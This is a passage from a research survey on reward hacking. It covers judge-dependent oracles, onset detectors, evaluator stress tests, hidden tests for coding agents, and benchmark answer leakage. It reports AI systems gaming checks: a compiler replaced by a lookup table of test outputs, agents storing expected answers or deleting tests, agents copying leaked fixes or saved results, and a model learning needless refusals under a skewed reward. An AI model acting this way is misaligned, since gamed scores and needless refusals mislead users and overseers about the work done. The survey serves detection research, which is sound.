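The two sets of readings differ. In the first sufficiency run, the gap was 0.458 at the end of training but 0.273 on 96 episodes. The order of the two control runs reversed. During training, the first run's value was 0.932 and the second's was 0.887, but the rescored values were 0.838 and 0.905. Using the small check to choose between them would have meant keeping the worse model.

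The rescoring also affected the fitted formula. In the first version, based on eight episodes, $\beta$ for optimistic verifiers was 3.29, and it fell to 1.81 in the revision. The researchers also changed the texts used to measure selection error in that revision, so the rescoring may account for only part of the drop.

More episodes don't help if the hack doesn't show up in the true score. The researchers tested six models on explanations of real access policies, again with an exact oracle. The padding model had the highest average $F_1$, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. Its recall was 0.965, because it cited nearly everything, and its precision was about the lowest of the six. An exact oracle computes the score without error, but the score's definition can still reward padding, so precision and recall are worth logging separately.

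### A stronger judge at evaluation time

Most tasks have no exact oracle. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* uses a stronger model instead. In its main task, a vision-language model receives an image and a request, and must answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is risky. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters on automatic rewards that take little compute. For evaluation, they used a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family and also gave it the request's risk label and a reference answer.

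The simplest reward, outcome-only, checks for refusal phrases and compares the result with the risk label. Refusing a risky request scores 6 points more than answering it, but answering a harmless one scores only 3 points more than refusing it. A model that can't tell them apart therefore scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one third. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 234 of the 649 requests (36%) were risky, so refusing everything scored higher than answering everything.

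The paper compares each trained model with the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started, using three main measures:

- The Reward Hacking Rate is the share of the trained model's answers that the judge labels as hacking.
- The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is the same share, counted only among answers that earned a higher training reward than the starting model's answer to the same request.
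- The Reward-Oracle Gap is the average change in quality. The judge scores both models' answers from 0 to 10, and the gap is the trained model's score minus the starting model's. A negative value means that training made the answers worse.

Despite its name, the Reward-Oracle Gap is not a proxy gap, because the training reward doesn't enter into it.

If 40 of 100 answers are hacks, and 30 of the 60 answers whose reward rose are hacks, the Reward Hacking Rate is 40% and the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is 50%. The second rate is higher whenever hacks are more likely than other answers to have gained reward. The researchers found this pattern under two rewards, at the smallest and largest model sizes, and concluded that reinforcement learning creates failures. But the starting model's answer to the same request may also have been a hack, so the measure alone isn't enough to support that conclusion.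 To count new failures, the judge would have to label the starting model's answers too.

Direct comparisons with the starting model support the conclusion better. Under the outcome-only reward, the Reward-Oracle Gap was −0.98 for the smallest model and −0.64 for the largest. The judge scored 54.9% of answers below the starting model's even at 32 billion parameters.

An answer-aware reward, which adds credit for words shared with the reference answer, did better. The table shows results without ambiguous requests.

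| Model size | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Hacking rate, answer-aware plus image keywords | Reward-Oracle Gap, answer-aware | Answers made worse, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

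The answer-aware reward improved the average at every model size, but at least a quarter of the answers still got worse. Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate under every reward, for example from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model under the outcome-only reward.

Rewarding the model for mentioning objects in the image raised the hacking rate slightly at all four sizes. The researchers attribute this to the keyword check, which a model can satisfy by naming objects without using them. With 320 test requests, each increase is about as large as its standard error, so the main evidence for an effect is that the rate rose at every size.

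To test a better check, the researchers switched to chart questions and had the 235-billion-parameter model judge during training whether answers fit the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But this model was also the oracle used to measure hacking, so its verdict was no longer held out once it supplied part of the reward. A model that had learned to get high scores from this judge would also look better in the evaluation. The task also changed along with the check, so the experiment doesn't isolate the check's effect.

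The judge's instructions also limit what the hacking rate measures, because they describe hacking mainly as needless refusals and generic answers. The judge might not count a helpful answer to a dangerous request as hacking, though the quality score should fall.

### Three oracles and the same 45 answers

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much a result depends on the choice of judge in *ImpossibleRubrics*. They study rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria that one language model writes and another applies. Their tasks call for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. One task requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no trials of ivermectin for prevention. One criterion in a generated rubric gave full marks for "0.0%". An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer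 explaining that no figure could be derived scored 36.

Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer must include and must not claim. An attack counts as an exploit if the oracle, another language model, finds that it violates the certificate and if it scores at least as high as the honest answer.

For the comparison, Qin and colleagues kept 45 tasks, rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the oracle.

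| Oracle or rule for combining them | Exploits out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 30 |
| All three agree | 15 |
| At least two agree | 28 |
| Any one of them | 36 |

The verdict on 21 of the 45 attacks depends on which oracle a researcher uses. Switching from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.6-sol raises the exploit rate by 42 percentage points. That is more than the 31 points that separated rubrics by Opus 5 from rubrics by GPT-5.5 on these tasks under a single oracle. (The researchers had chosen the 45 tasks because earlier rubrics failed on them, so the rates are higher than on a typical task. On the broader set of 150, they ranged from 8% to 26% across eleven rubric writers.)

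It isn't clear which oracle is right. One of the researchers rated 40 other answers without seeing an Opus oracle's labels and agreed with it on 38, which counts in its favour. But GPT-5.6-sol rejected three of the supposedly honest reference answers, and an audit found real faults in all three, such as a figure credited to the wrong source. GPT-5.6-sol may just apply the certificates more literally. All three oracles read the same certificates and would share any mistake in them, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

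The total number of exploits can stay the same while individual verdicts change. An earlier evaluation with Opus 5, under a slightly different setup, also found 15 exploits among these attacks, but the two evaluations disagreed on four attacks.

A judge that is always equally strict is less of a problem for paired curves, because it would shift the oracle curve without moving its peak. The risk is that a judge's strictness changes with the style of the answers, since training changes that style. Scoring the same checkpoints with a second judge can reveal some of these cases. The researcher should choose the judges and the rule for combining them before seeing the results, because the 45 attacks above can yield an exploit rate of 33%, 62% or 80% depending on the rule.

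## Detecting the start of reward hacking without the true score

Running a strong judge on every training answer is expensive, and many developers have no judge they trust more than the one supplying the reward. A detector that needs only the ordinary training log would help them. Researchers can test such a detector on runs where they do have a truer score. They use that score to determine when hacking began, then compare that point with the one the detector finds without the score.

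Moya and colleagues proved that no one can detect a hack from the reward record without other information about correctness. Most of the detectors below therefore make assumptions about what a hack looks like and can miss hacks that don't fit them.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

The most controlled test comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the reward is the score a language model judge gives each answer against a rubric. Real judges have several biases at once, so it's hard to tell when a model began to exploit one of them. The researchers therefore added a bias of their own.

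They used Qwen3.5-27B as two judges. The first scored the answer against the rubric. The second looked for one feature, such as an answer praising itself, and returned $b = 1$ if it was there and 0 otherwise. The training reward was

$$J_{\text{proxy}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b.$$

The clean score serves as the oracle. It is a language model's judgement and has that model's biases, so it is truer only in that it leaves out the added bonus.

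The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). The bonus rewarded either particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed format. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and bonus produced hacking. Tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench did not, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features by chance.

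Reward hacking could leave the model worse than it was before training. Its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, but rose to 47.4 after training without a bonus.

Hacking began much sooner with some shortcuts than with others. On VerInstruct, it began at about step 116 with the favoured words and at about step 478 with self-praise. In the first 60 steps, the odds that an answer used the favoured words were 1.09 times as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself makes a shortcut more common if it tends to appear in good answers.

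### Defining the start

Hacking usually spreads gradually, so when it starts depends on how the start is defined. Wang and colleagues track two signals at each step. One is the average proxy gap, which here is exactly half the share of answers that earned the bonus. The other is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, according to fixed text-matching rules.

The researchers smooth both signals over five steps, then look for the first step at which each signal exceeds its threshold. They use three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, meaning that 16%, 20% or 24% of answers earned the bonus) and four for the shortcut's share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the twelve threshold pairs gives a candidate step. The most common candidate is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest candidates bound the reference interval.

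For self-praise on HealthBench, the interval is only steps 460 to 466. For the format bonus on VerInstruct, it runs from step 301 to 443, with 301 as the reference onset, so a detector that puts the onset at step 400 isn't clearly wrong.

Neither signal requires the clean score to fall, so the reference onset marks when the model began collecting the bonus at a noticeable rate, which may be before its answers get worse. In a blind check, five of the paper's authors rated how visible the shortcut was in 120 answers, and all five agreed on 85. This agreement supports the labels for individual answers but doesn't show which step should count as the start.

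### What the detection agent receives

Wang and colleagues' detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading the log, running calculations and tracking hypotheses. It receives a copy of the log with the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and total proxy score. The researchers remove the clean score, the bonus, the text-matching results and the reference onset from this copy.

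RHDA typically starts by comparing early and late answers. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it counts how often the pattern appears at different steps to narrow down where the increase began. In one HealthBench run, it found that answers had begun to end with phrases containing "feel free" and traced the phrase back to step 91, which exactly matches the reference onset.

Reward hacking might still be detectable from the remaining proxy score. If clean scores never exceed 1, any total above 1 must include the bonus. The researchers rescaled the scores, but that doesn't hide this. A real judge's biases wouldn't add a fixed amount to the score, so they could be harder to find.

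The researchers grade each prediction in two ways. For a predicted step $t$, reference onset $t_{\text{ref}}$ and reference interval $[L, U]$, the point and interval distances are

$$d_p = |t - t_{\text{ref}}|, \qquad d_I = \max\{L - t,\; 0,\; t - U\}.$$

In the format run, for example, RHDA flagged step 383. Its point distance is 82, but its interval distance is 0 because 383 lies between 301 and 443.

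### Results on six runs

Wang and colleagues compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on four different models. They also tested two chain-of-thought monitors, which read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. These monitors checked three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, with no tools and no memory between checks. The table adds up the distances over the six runs in which reward hacking occurred.

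| Detector | Total point distance | Total interval distance | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | 217 on three runs | 172 on three runs | 3 |
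| Chain-of-thought monitor with proxy score | 300 on three runs | 255 on three runs | 3 |

For comparison, predicting the same onset step for every run would give a total point distance of at least 964. RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus was within 16 steps of the reference onset on every run except the format run.

Both chain-of-thought monitors missed the reward hacking in all three HealthBench runs, and access to the proxy score didn't help. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in more and more answers. A monitor that checks each step separately can't detect that increase.

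The general-purpose agents found hacking in all six runs, although some of their repeated attempts raised no alert. They sometimes placed its start far from the reference. Opus put the start at step 121 in the format run, 180 steps too early, and Haiku was 302 steps too early on HealthBench self-praise. Random variation between attempts alone does not explain these errors. On the four runs where the researchers measured variation, repeated predictions typically differed from their average by about 7 steps for Opus, 8 for RHDA and 164 for the basic chain-of-thought monitor.

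RHDA cost about 5 cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus. Limiting tool calls often made RHDA's predictions much too late, because it found the shortcut only once it was obvious.

All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often RHDA raises false alarms. An agent that reported hacking in every log would also have missed nothing. The two runs in which the bias didn't take hold would have been natural controls.

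RHDA also had the complete log. It could use an obvious shortcut at step 600 to recognise a subtle one at step 120, which a developer at step 130 can't do. The experiment shows that the agent can identify when a hack began after the run is over, but not that it could have stopped the run in time.

### Evaluator stress tests

Another approach is to change something that shouldn't affect the score. If a simulated robot loses most of its reward after a tiny change in friction, it was probably exploiting a flaw in the simulator. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) applies the same idea to answers scored by a language-model judge.

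Their detector rewrites each answer five times with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five times with different content. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average drops in score, the test statistic is

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The detector flags answers with $G$ above 0.6. Suppose an answer scores 8, and its average score is 6 after the format changes and 7.5 after the content changes. Then $G$ is 2/2.5 = 0.8, and the detector flags it.

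$G$ can fall outside the range 0 to 1 when a rewrite raises the score, although the paper says it always lies within that range. In one of the paper's examples, the two drops are 0.31 and −0.12, so $G$ is about 1.6. If the content rewrites raise the score by more than the format rewrites lower it, $G$ is negative and the detector passes an answer whose score depends heavily on format.

In its headline result, the framework detected reward hacking with 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes of reinforcement-learning agents in games and simulations. These figures are weak evidence for detection without the true reward, because two of the six detectors in the ensemble directly compare the proxy reward with the true reward. Removing either of those two lowered F1 (which combines precision and recall) from 0.800 to about 0.76, a larger drop than removing any other detector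 caused.

None of the six detectors, as the paper describes them, changes the environment and measures the effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), included the same detectors and the same two figures. It lists the need for well-defined true objectives as a limitation.

The test split also held out combinations of environment and training algorithm rather than whole environments, so a detector could be tuned on the game Breakout with one algorithm and tested on Breakout with another. When the researchers tuned on one type of environment and tested on another, F1 fell from about 0.8 to between 0.64 and 0.72.

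Precision also depends on how common hacking is. The experts labelled 21.3% of episodes as hacks, which implies that the detectors flagged about 6% of the rest. If only 2% of episodes were hacks, about one flag in five would be correct at the same error rates.

The language-model experiments provide better evidence for the stress test itself. It caught 76.4% of hacks that depended on format, but only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattering agreement and invented citations, which score well in any format. A second detector caught 67% to 71% of those by tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. The paper says no new human labels are needed after calibration, but it's hard to see how anyone could keep computing that correlation without them.

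The same caution applies to the paper's early warnings, which came a median of three checkpoints before human raters preferred the original model's answers. In the summarisation experiment, a fall in the correlation with human scores triggered the warning. This method is useful to a developer who can pay for regular human ratings, but it requires the true score.

### Outliers in a reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for signs of hacking in how the reward model represents answers. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers and learns to keep only what helps predict human preferences. They found that the numbers for hacked answers are far from those for answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning.

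To measure how far, the researchers calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the earlier answers' representations. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer $s$ is

$$D^2(s) = (s - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s - \mu).$$

$D^2$ is a squared distance, rescaled so that a deviation counts more in directions where the earlier answers varied little. If those answers follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least this large. The detector flags an answer if that probability is below 1%. The share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP. It should be about 1% if training hasn't changed the answers.

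To check the measure, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers as hacked if they were overly cautious, off-topic, verbose or repetitive. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the hacked answers lay far from the earlier ones, while ordinary answers stayed close. This pattern did not hold reliably in a standard reward model. The distance calculation did not use the labels, so they are an independent check on it, although another judge might have labelled some answers differently.

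The paper also reports that, with a standard reward model, GPT-4's preference for the trained model over the starting model fell late in training while MOP rose. This is more informative than the finding that MOP rises when outliers appear, which is true by definition because MOP counts outliers.

The distance measures how much an answer has changed, not how bad it is. A model that learned a better way to answer could also produce outliers, and the detector would miss a hack that resembled the earlier answers. GPT-4's instructions also describe familiar kinds of hacking, so both the detector and the check on it could miss an unfamiliar one.

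### Leakage through thresholds and settings

Setting a detector's threshold on the same labelled runs that supply its reported accuracy inflates that accuracy most when there are few runs. Suppose a useless detector gives random scores to $n$ hacked runs and $n$ honest ones, and a researcher picks the threshold that classifies the most runs correctly. The expected accuracy on those same runs is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4n}\left(\frac{4^n}{\binom{2n}{n}} - 1\right).$$

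| Labelled runs | Expected accuracy of a random detector after tuning |
|---|---|
| 6 | 68% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 200 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 51% |

On new runs, the accuracy would be 50% in every row. Tuning several settings at once would make the overstatement larger.

Akter and colleagues chose the thresholds for their game and simulation detectors by cross-validation on the same 2,156 episodes that supplied the reported results. Cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn, but choosing the threshold that scores best on the held-out parts still uses their labels. The effect is probably small. F1 stayed above 0.75 at all 243 combinations of settings they tried, so choosing among them can account for less than 0.05 of the reported 0.80. When they kept the language-model stress test's threshold fixed and switched to three new kinds of rewriting, F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. The stress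 test therefore still detects format tricks, even if its reported F1 is a little high.

Leakage can also come from the design of a detector. Wang and colleagues used the reference onsets only to grade predictions and hid them from all the detectors. But they had already run an exploratory version of RHDA on one of the six test runs, the VerInstruct log with the word bonus. That version compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the start at step 631, when the reference was step 116. Anyone who saw that failure could have improved the agent with this log in mind.

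The comparison depends heavily on that run, where Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus was 104 steps off and the better RHDA, which uses the same underlying model, was 16 off. Without that run, Claude Code has the smaller total point distance, 94 to RHDA's 104, though RHDA still has the smaller interval distance, 11 to 21. The results still show that an agent can locate an injected shortcut from the log alone, but they don't establish that RHDA's specialized workflow is better than a general-purpose agent's.

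Fresh labels from outsiders reduce this risk if the developers finalize the detector before seeing them. *Open-Endedness Bench*, a benchmark from October 2026, flagged 10 of 11 runs that outside auditors had ruled cheating. Even if the benchmark wasn't tuned on these runs, the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 59% to almost 100%. The sample also includes only cheating runs, so we can't use it to estimate how often the benchmark would flag an honest one.

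A detector can also lose its value as evidence when developers use it to choose a model. Miao and colleagues propose using MOP to tune training settings and to decide when to stop. A developer could really do this, since MOP needs no oracle once the reward model exists, so the resulting model is a fair example of what the method can produce. But MOP is then part of the selection rule. Choosing the setting with the fewest outliers favours settings that prevent hacking, but also settings that lead to hacks the distance can't detect. (Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a training penalty, which puts even more pressure on it.)

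Suppose models trained with two different settings both hack on 10% of prompts, but the second model's hacks look more like earlier answers. Choosing the setting with the lower MOP would favour the second, and its low reading would look like an improvement. GPT-4 labels could reveal the mistake if GPT-4 could recognise the hacks and nobody had used the labels to choose the setting, the threshold or the distance measure.

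## Hidden tests for coding agents

In software, hidden tests can provide a truer score without a stronger judge. A developer can write more tests than the coding agent gets to see, let the agent work against the visible ones, and run the hidden ones on the finished program. The visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate is then a proxy gap.

### Testing features together

SpecBench, a benchmark from May 2026, uses hidden tests that differ in kind from the visible ones. Its 30 tasks ask coding agents to build complete programs from written specifications. The programs range from a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of 110,000 lines.

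Each visible test exercises one feature, while the hidden tests combine features as real use would. On the database task, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden test might also group the rows and filter the groups in the same query. The researchers intended the hidden tests to require nothing beyond the specification, so an agent that implemented the whole specification should pass both sets.

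Every frontier agent got close to full marks on the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden tests, especially the smaller models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

The gap also grew with program size, by 28 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code according to the abstract and 27 according to the main text. That amounts to about 50 points between the smallest and largest tasks. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). Predicting a task's gap from its size would give a typical error only 11% smaller than guessing the average every time.

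The programming language also changes with program size. Seven of the nine smallest tasks are in Python, while eight of the nine largest are in C and the other is in Go, so some of the trend could come from the language.

### A lookup table in place of a compiler

The clearest hack in SpecBench came from an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The finished program recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

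Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, an outer search program, prompted the agent for many versions and kept the one with the best score on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler in favor of the table.

The hidden tests exposed the hack because AIDE couldn't see them. If AIDE had selected by hidden score, it would have kept the real compiler, but a developer with only the visible tests would still have ended up with the table.

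The researchers found that extra search can preserve or widen the gap when the visible tests mainly reward single features. They also compared three search strategies, and the choice of strategy mattered less than the capability of the underlying model.

### Hacked or unfinished

When the researchers inspected the code, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was what they call feature isolation. For example, one database program handled joining, grouping and filtering in separate pieces of code that didn't share information about columns. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

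SpecBench counts this as reward hacking because it defines hacking by the gap. This definition has some merit, since the agent had the full specification and a user who saw a score of 100% would be badly misled whatever the agent was trying to do.

An unfinished program can produce the same gap even if the agent took no shortcuts. Suppose every feature works alone, and any two features work together 95% of the time. A test that combines five features involves ten pairs, so if the pairs fail independently, it passes about 60% of the time. The resulting gap of 40 points is nearly as large as Claude Code's. Larger programs usually have more features to combine, so this gap would tend to grow with code size too. A program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero because it fails both the visible and the hidden tests.

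One way to separate the two explanations is to show the agent some tests that combine features. If the gap closes, the agent could have made the features work together but had no incentive to. The researchers tried this while keeping the hidden tests fixed, and the results varied widely:

- On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9.
- On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points.
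- On several other tasks, it barely moved, which suggests that the agents couldn't get the combinations right even with tests to guide them.

The database result is the best evidence that better visible tests can help, but that task has only 11 hidden tests. Each is worth 9 points, so the improvement is roughly three tests per run.

The gap therefore shows how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, but it is a poor measure of hacking. Features that each work separately are part of what the user asked for, whereas the lookup table is useless for compiling a new program. Someone has to read the code to tell which of the two caused a gap.

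The researchers also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, independently of SpecBench. Claude had checked its work with the GCC torture suite, a public collection of more than 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as a function call with too many arguments. The torture suite doesn't cover such cases because it checks only that valid programs run correctly.

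The 14.5-point gap, which the researchers describe as reward hacking in human-guided development, looks more like an ordinary blind spot, since nobody had used SpecBench's visible tests to improve the compiler. The gap is also probably understated, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite. Those tests were not held out for this compiler, which passes the full suite. If it passed all 150, it passed 99 of the other 149 (66%), and the gap on tests that were new to it was about 31 points.

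Agents can also pass hidden tests without delivering what the user asked for. In *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested*, agents worked with an accurate completion check whose source code they couldn't read. They got near-perfect scores by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, while the library the user had requested was unused or missing. The paper doesn't call this reward hacking, because the check was accurate. A test that called the library would have exposed the problem, but more hidden tests of the demo wouldn't have.

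### Different results in an earlier version

An earlier version of the SpecBench paper, which the current version reprints as an appendix, used other benchmarks, so readers may find quite different numbers. In that study, agents spent 100 steps trying to improve code, and the researchers counted a result as hacked if the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. This happened in 73.8% of attempts on Kernel-Bench, a set of 43 tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors, and in 46.8% of attempts on ten algorithm problems from ALE-Bench.

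The Kernel-Bench figure probably counts some legitimate improvements as hacks. The visible score was the speed of one piece of code (a kernel) on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only about 1%. Timing noise could easily hide that gain, and the improvement would then count as a hack.

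The gap between visible and real improvements grew with more optimisation. The share of Kernel-Bench tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

The researchers also tested whether agents would hack less if they sometimes reviewed their own work for signs of hacking. The table gives the average hacking rate across three models.

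| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the four settings look good on Kernel-Bench, but a developer could identify them only from the hidden scores. Without those scores, the developer could just as easily have picked 10% or 20%, which made no improvement. It's also hard to see why 15% should work when the settings on either side of it don't. On ALE-Bench, the best Kernel-Bench setting raised the hacking rate by more than 20 points. The researchers reported all the settings and said that the benefit didn't transfer.

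### Holding back tests at random

A simpler design takes the hidden tests from the same pool as the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark first released in November 2025, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used 154 difficult programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, they hid a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent had ten minutes and could read and edit the remaining tests and the script that ran them, which made cheating easy.

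The researchers looked for hacks by running the hidden tests, checking whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and using language models to judge the submitted code. A person reviewed any solution that one of these checks flagged. The researchers distinguished outright hacks, such as storing the expected answers, from heuristics, which are partial methods that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. For example, a heuristic might solve small cases properly and return 0 for all large ones.

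Nine of the problems had tests that were faulty or accepted only one of several correct answers. The results below are for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 on the other 145, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

| Verdict after review | Passed all tests | Failed only hidden tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Outright hack | 0 | 1 | 2 |

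The hidden tests alone would have flagged the six solutions in the middle column, of which two were legitimate attempts whose algorithm was too slow, three were heuristics, and only one was an outright hack. They would have missed the other two outright hacks, which also failed the visible tests because the agent had stored only some of the answers. A developer would have rejected those two programs anyway, but a study of how often agents try to cheat has to count them.

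The three heuristics that passed every test point to a weakness in random splitting. A heuristic that gives the right answer on 90% of inputs has a 35% chance of passing ten hidden tests. Hidden tests drawn from the same pool as the visible tests are good at exposing memorised answers, but they have the same gaps. SpecBench's combined tests fill some of those gaps, but they also flag much more unfinished work.

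Checking for edited files also worked poorly. On the 145 sound problems, it flagged six solutions, all from Google's Gemini CLI, and all six were correct. In five cases, the agent had deleted the test script after passing the tests, probably out of a trained habit of tidying up.

The language-model judges did best. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed none of the known hacks or heuristics. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little to a good judge. That may be true for short contest programs, but the evidence is limited. People reviewed only 27 problems in full, nearly all because a detector had flagged them, and spot-checked some of the rest, so a hack that no detector caught would probably never have been counted as a miss. GPT-5 also judged some of its own work, because it was the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The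 researchers note that other studies have had less success with judges, particularly on larger codebases.

The agents cheated at a far higher rate on the nine faulty problems. Codex stored expected answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two, compared with one, three and none of the 145 sound problems. One of each agent's hacks on the faulty problems also passed the hidden tests.

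### Comparing with Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic runs similar checks and reports them in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Anthropic (2025) included reward-hacking evaluations in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and later corrected some of its figures. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives results from hidden tests and from a classifier, which Gabor and colleagues compared with their own.

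| | Anthropic's tasks | EvilGenie |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, hidden tests | 5% | 4.2% of all solutions, or 8.7% of those that passed the visible tests |
| Sonnet 4, model judge or classifier | 14% | 4.5% for outright hacks, 25.3% with heuristics |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1% by either method | 0% |

The 5% and 4.2% are close but may not be comparable. It isn't clear whether Anthropic divided by all solutions or only by those that passed the visible tests, or whether its classifier counts heuristics, which makes a difference of more than 20 points in EvilGenie. Nobody outside the company can settle either point, because Anthropic hasn't released the tasks or shown how accurate the classifier is.

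Both sources show less hacking in the newer model. Gabor and colleagues caution that a fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve, and that newer models might still hack on harder problems.

### When the agent can find the answers

All of these methods assume that the agent doesn't have the answers. If it copies a correct solution, the program passes both the visible and hidden tests, so the gap is zero.

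This is a serious problem for benchmarks built from real bugs in public software, because the fixes are public too. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. A language model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, one such benchmark, without knowing which had succeeded. It found that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history. Cursor then blocked both sources and ran the benchmark again.

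| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Answers within reach | Answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks, but blocking access lowered its score by only 14 points, much less than the 63% might suggest. If blocking affected only the tasks where it had retrieved the fix, the model could solve about three quarters of them on its own. The retrieval rate therefore measures how often the model took the shortcut, while the drop in score is closer to a measure of how much the shortcut raised its score. The drop may slightly overstate this effect, since blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately use.

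Leaked answers can change which model a developer chooses. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor listed 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth with open access and last with the answers blocked. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 0.3 points when the answers were blocked and rose from fifteenth to eighth. Cursor made these measurements itself, but they are more believable because they reflect badly on its own model, Composer 2.5.

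Agents can also find answers without using the web. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that agents reviewing commercial contracts found saved results from earlier evaluations in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of 47 cases, while the same system scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox (an isolated environment) with no tools. On six sets of cases, all runs with access to old results scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

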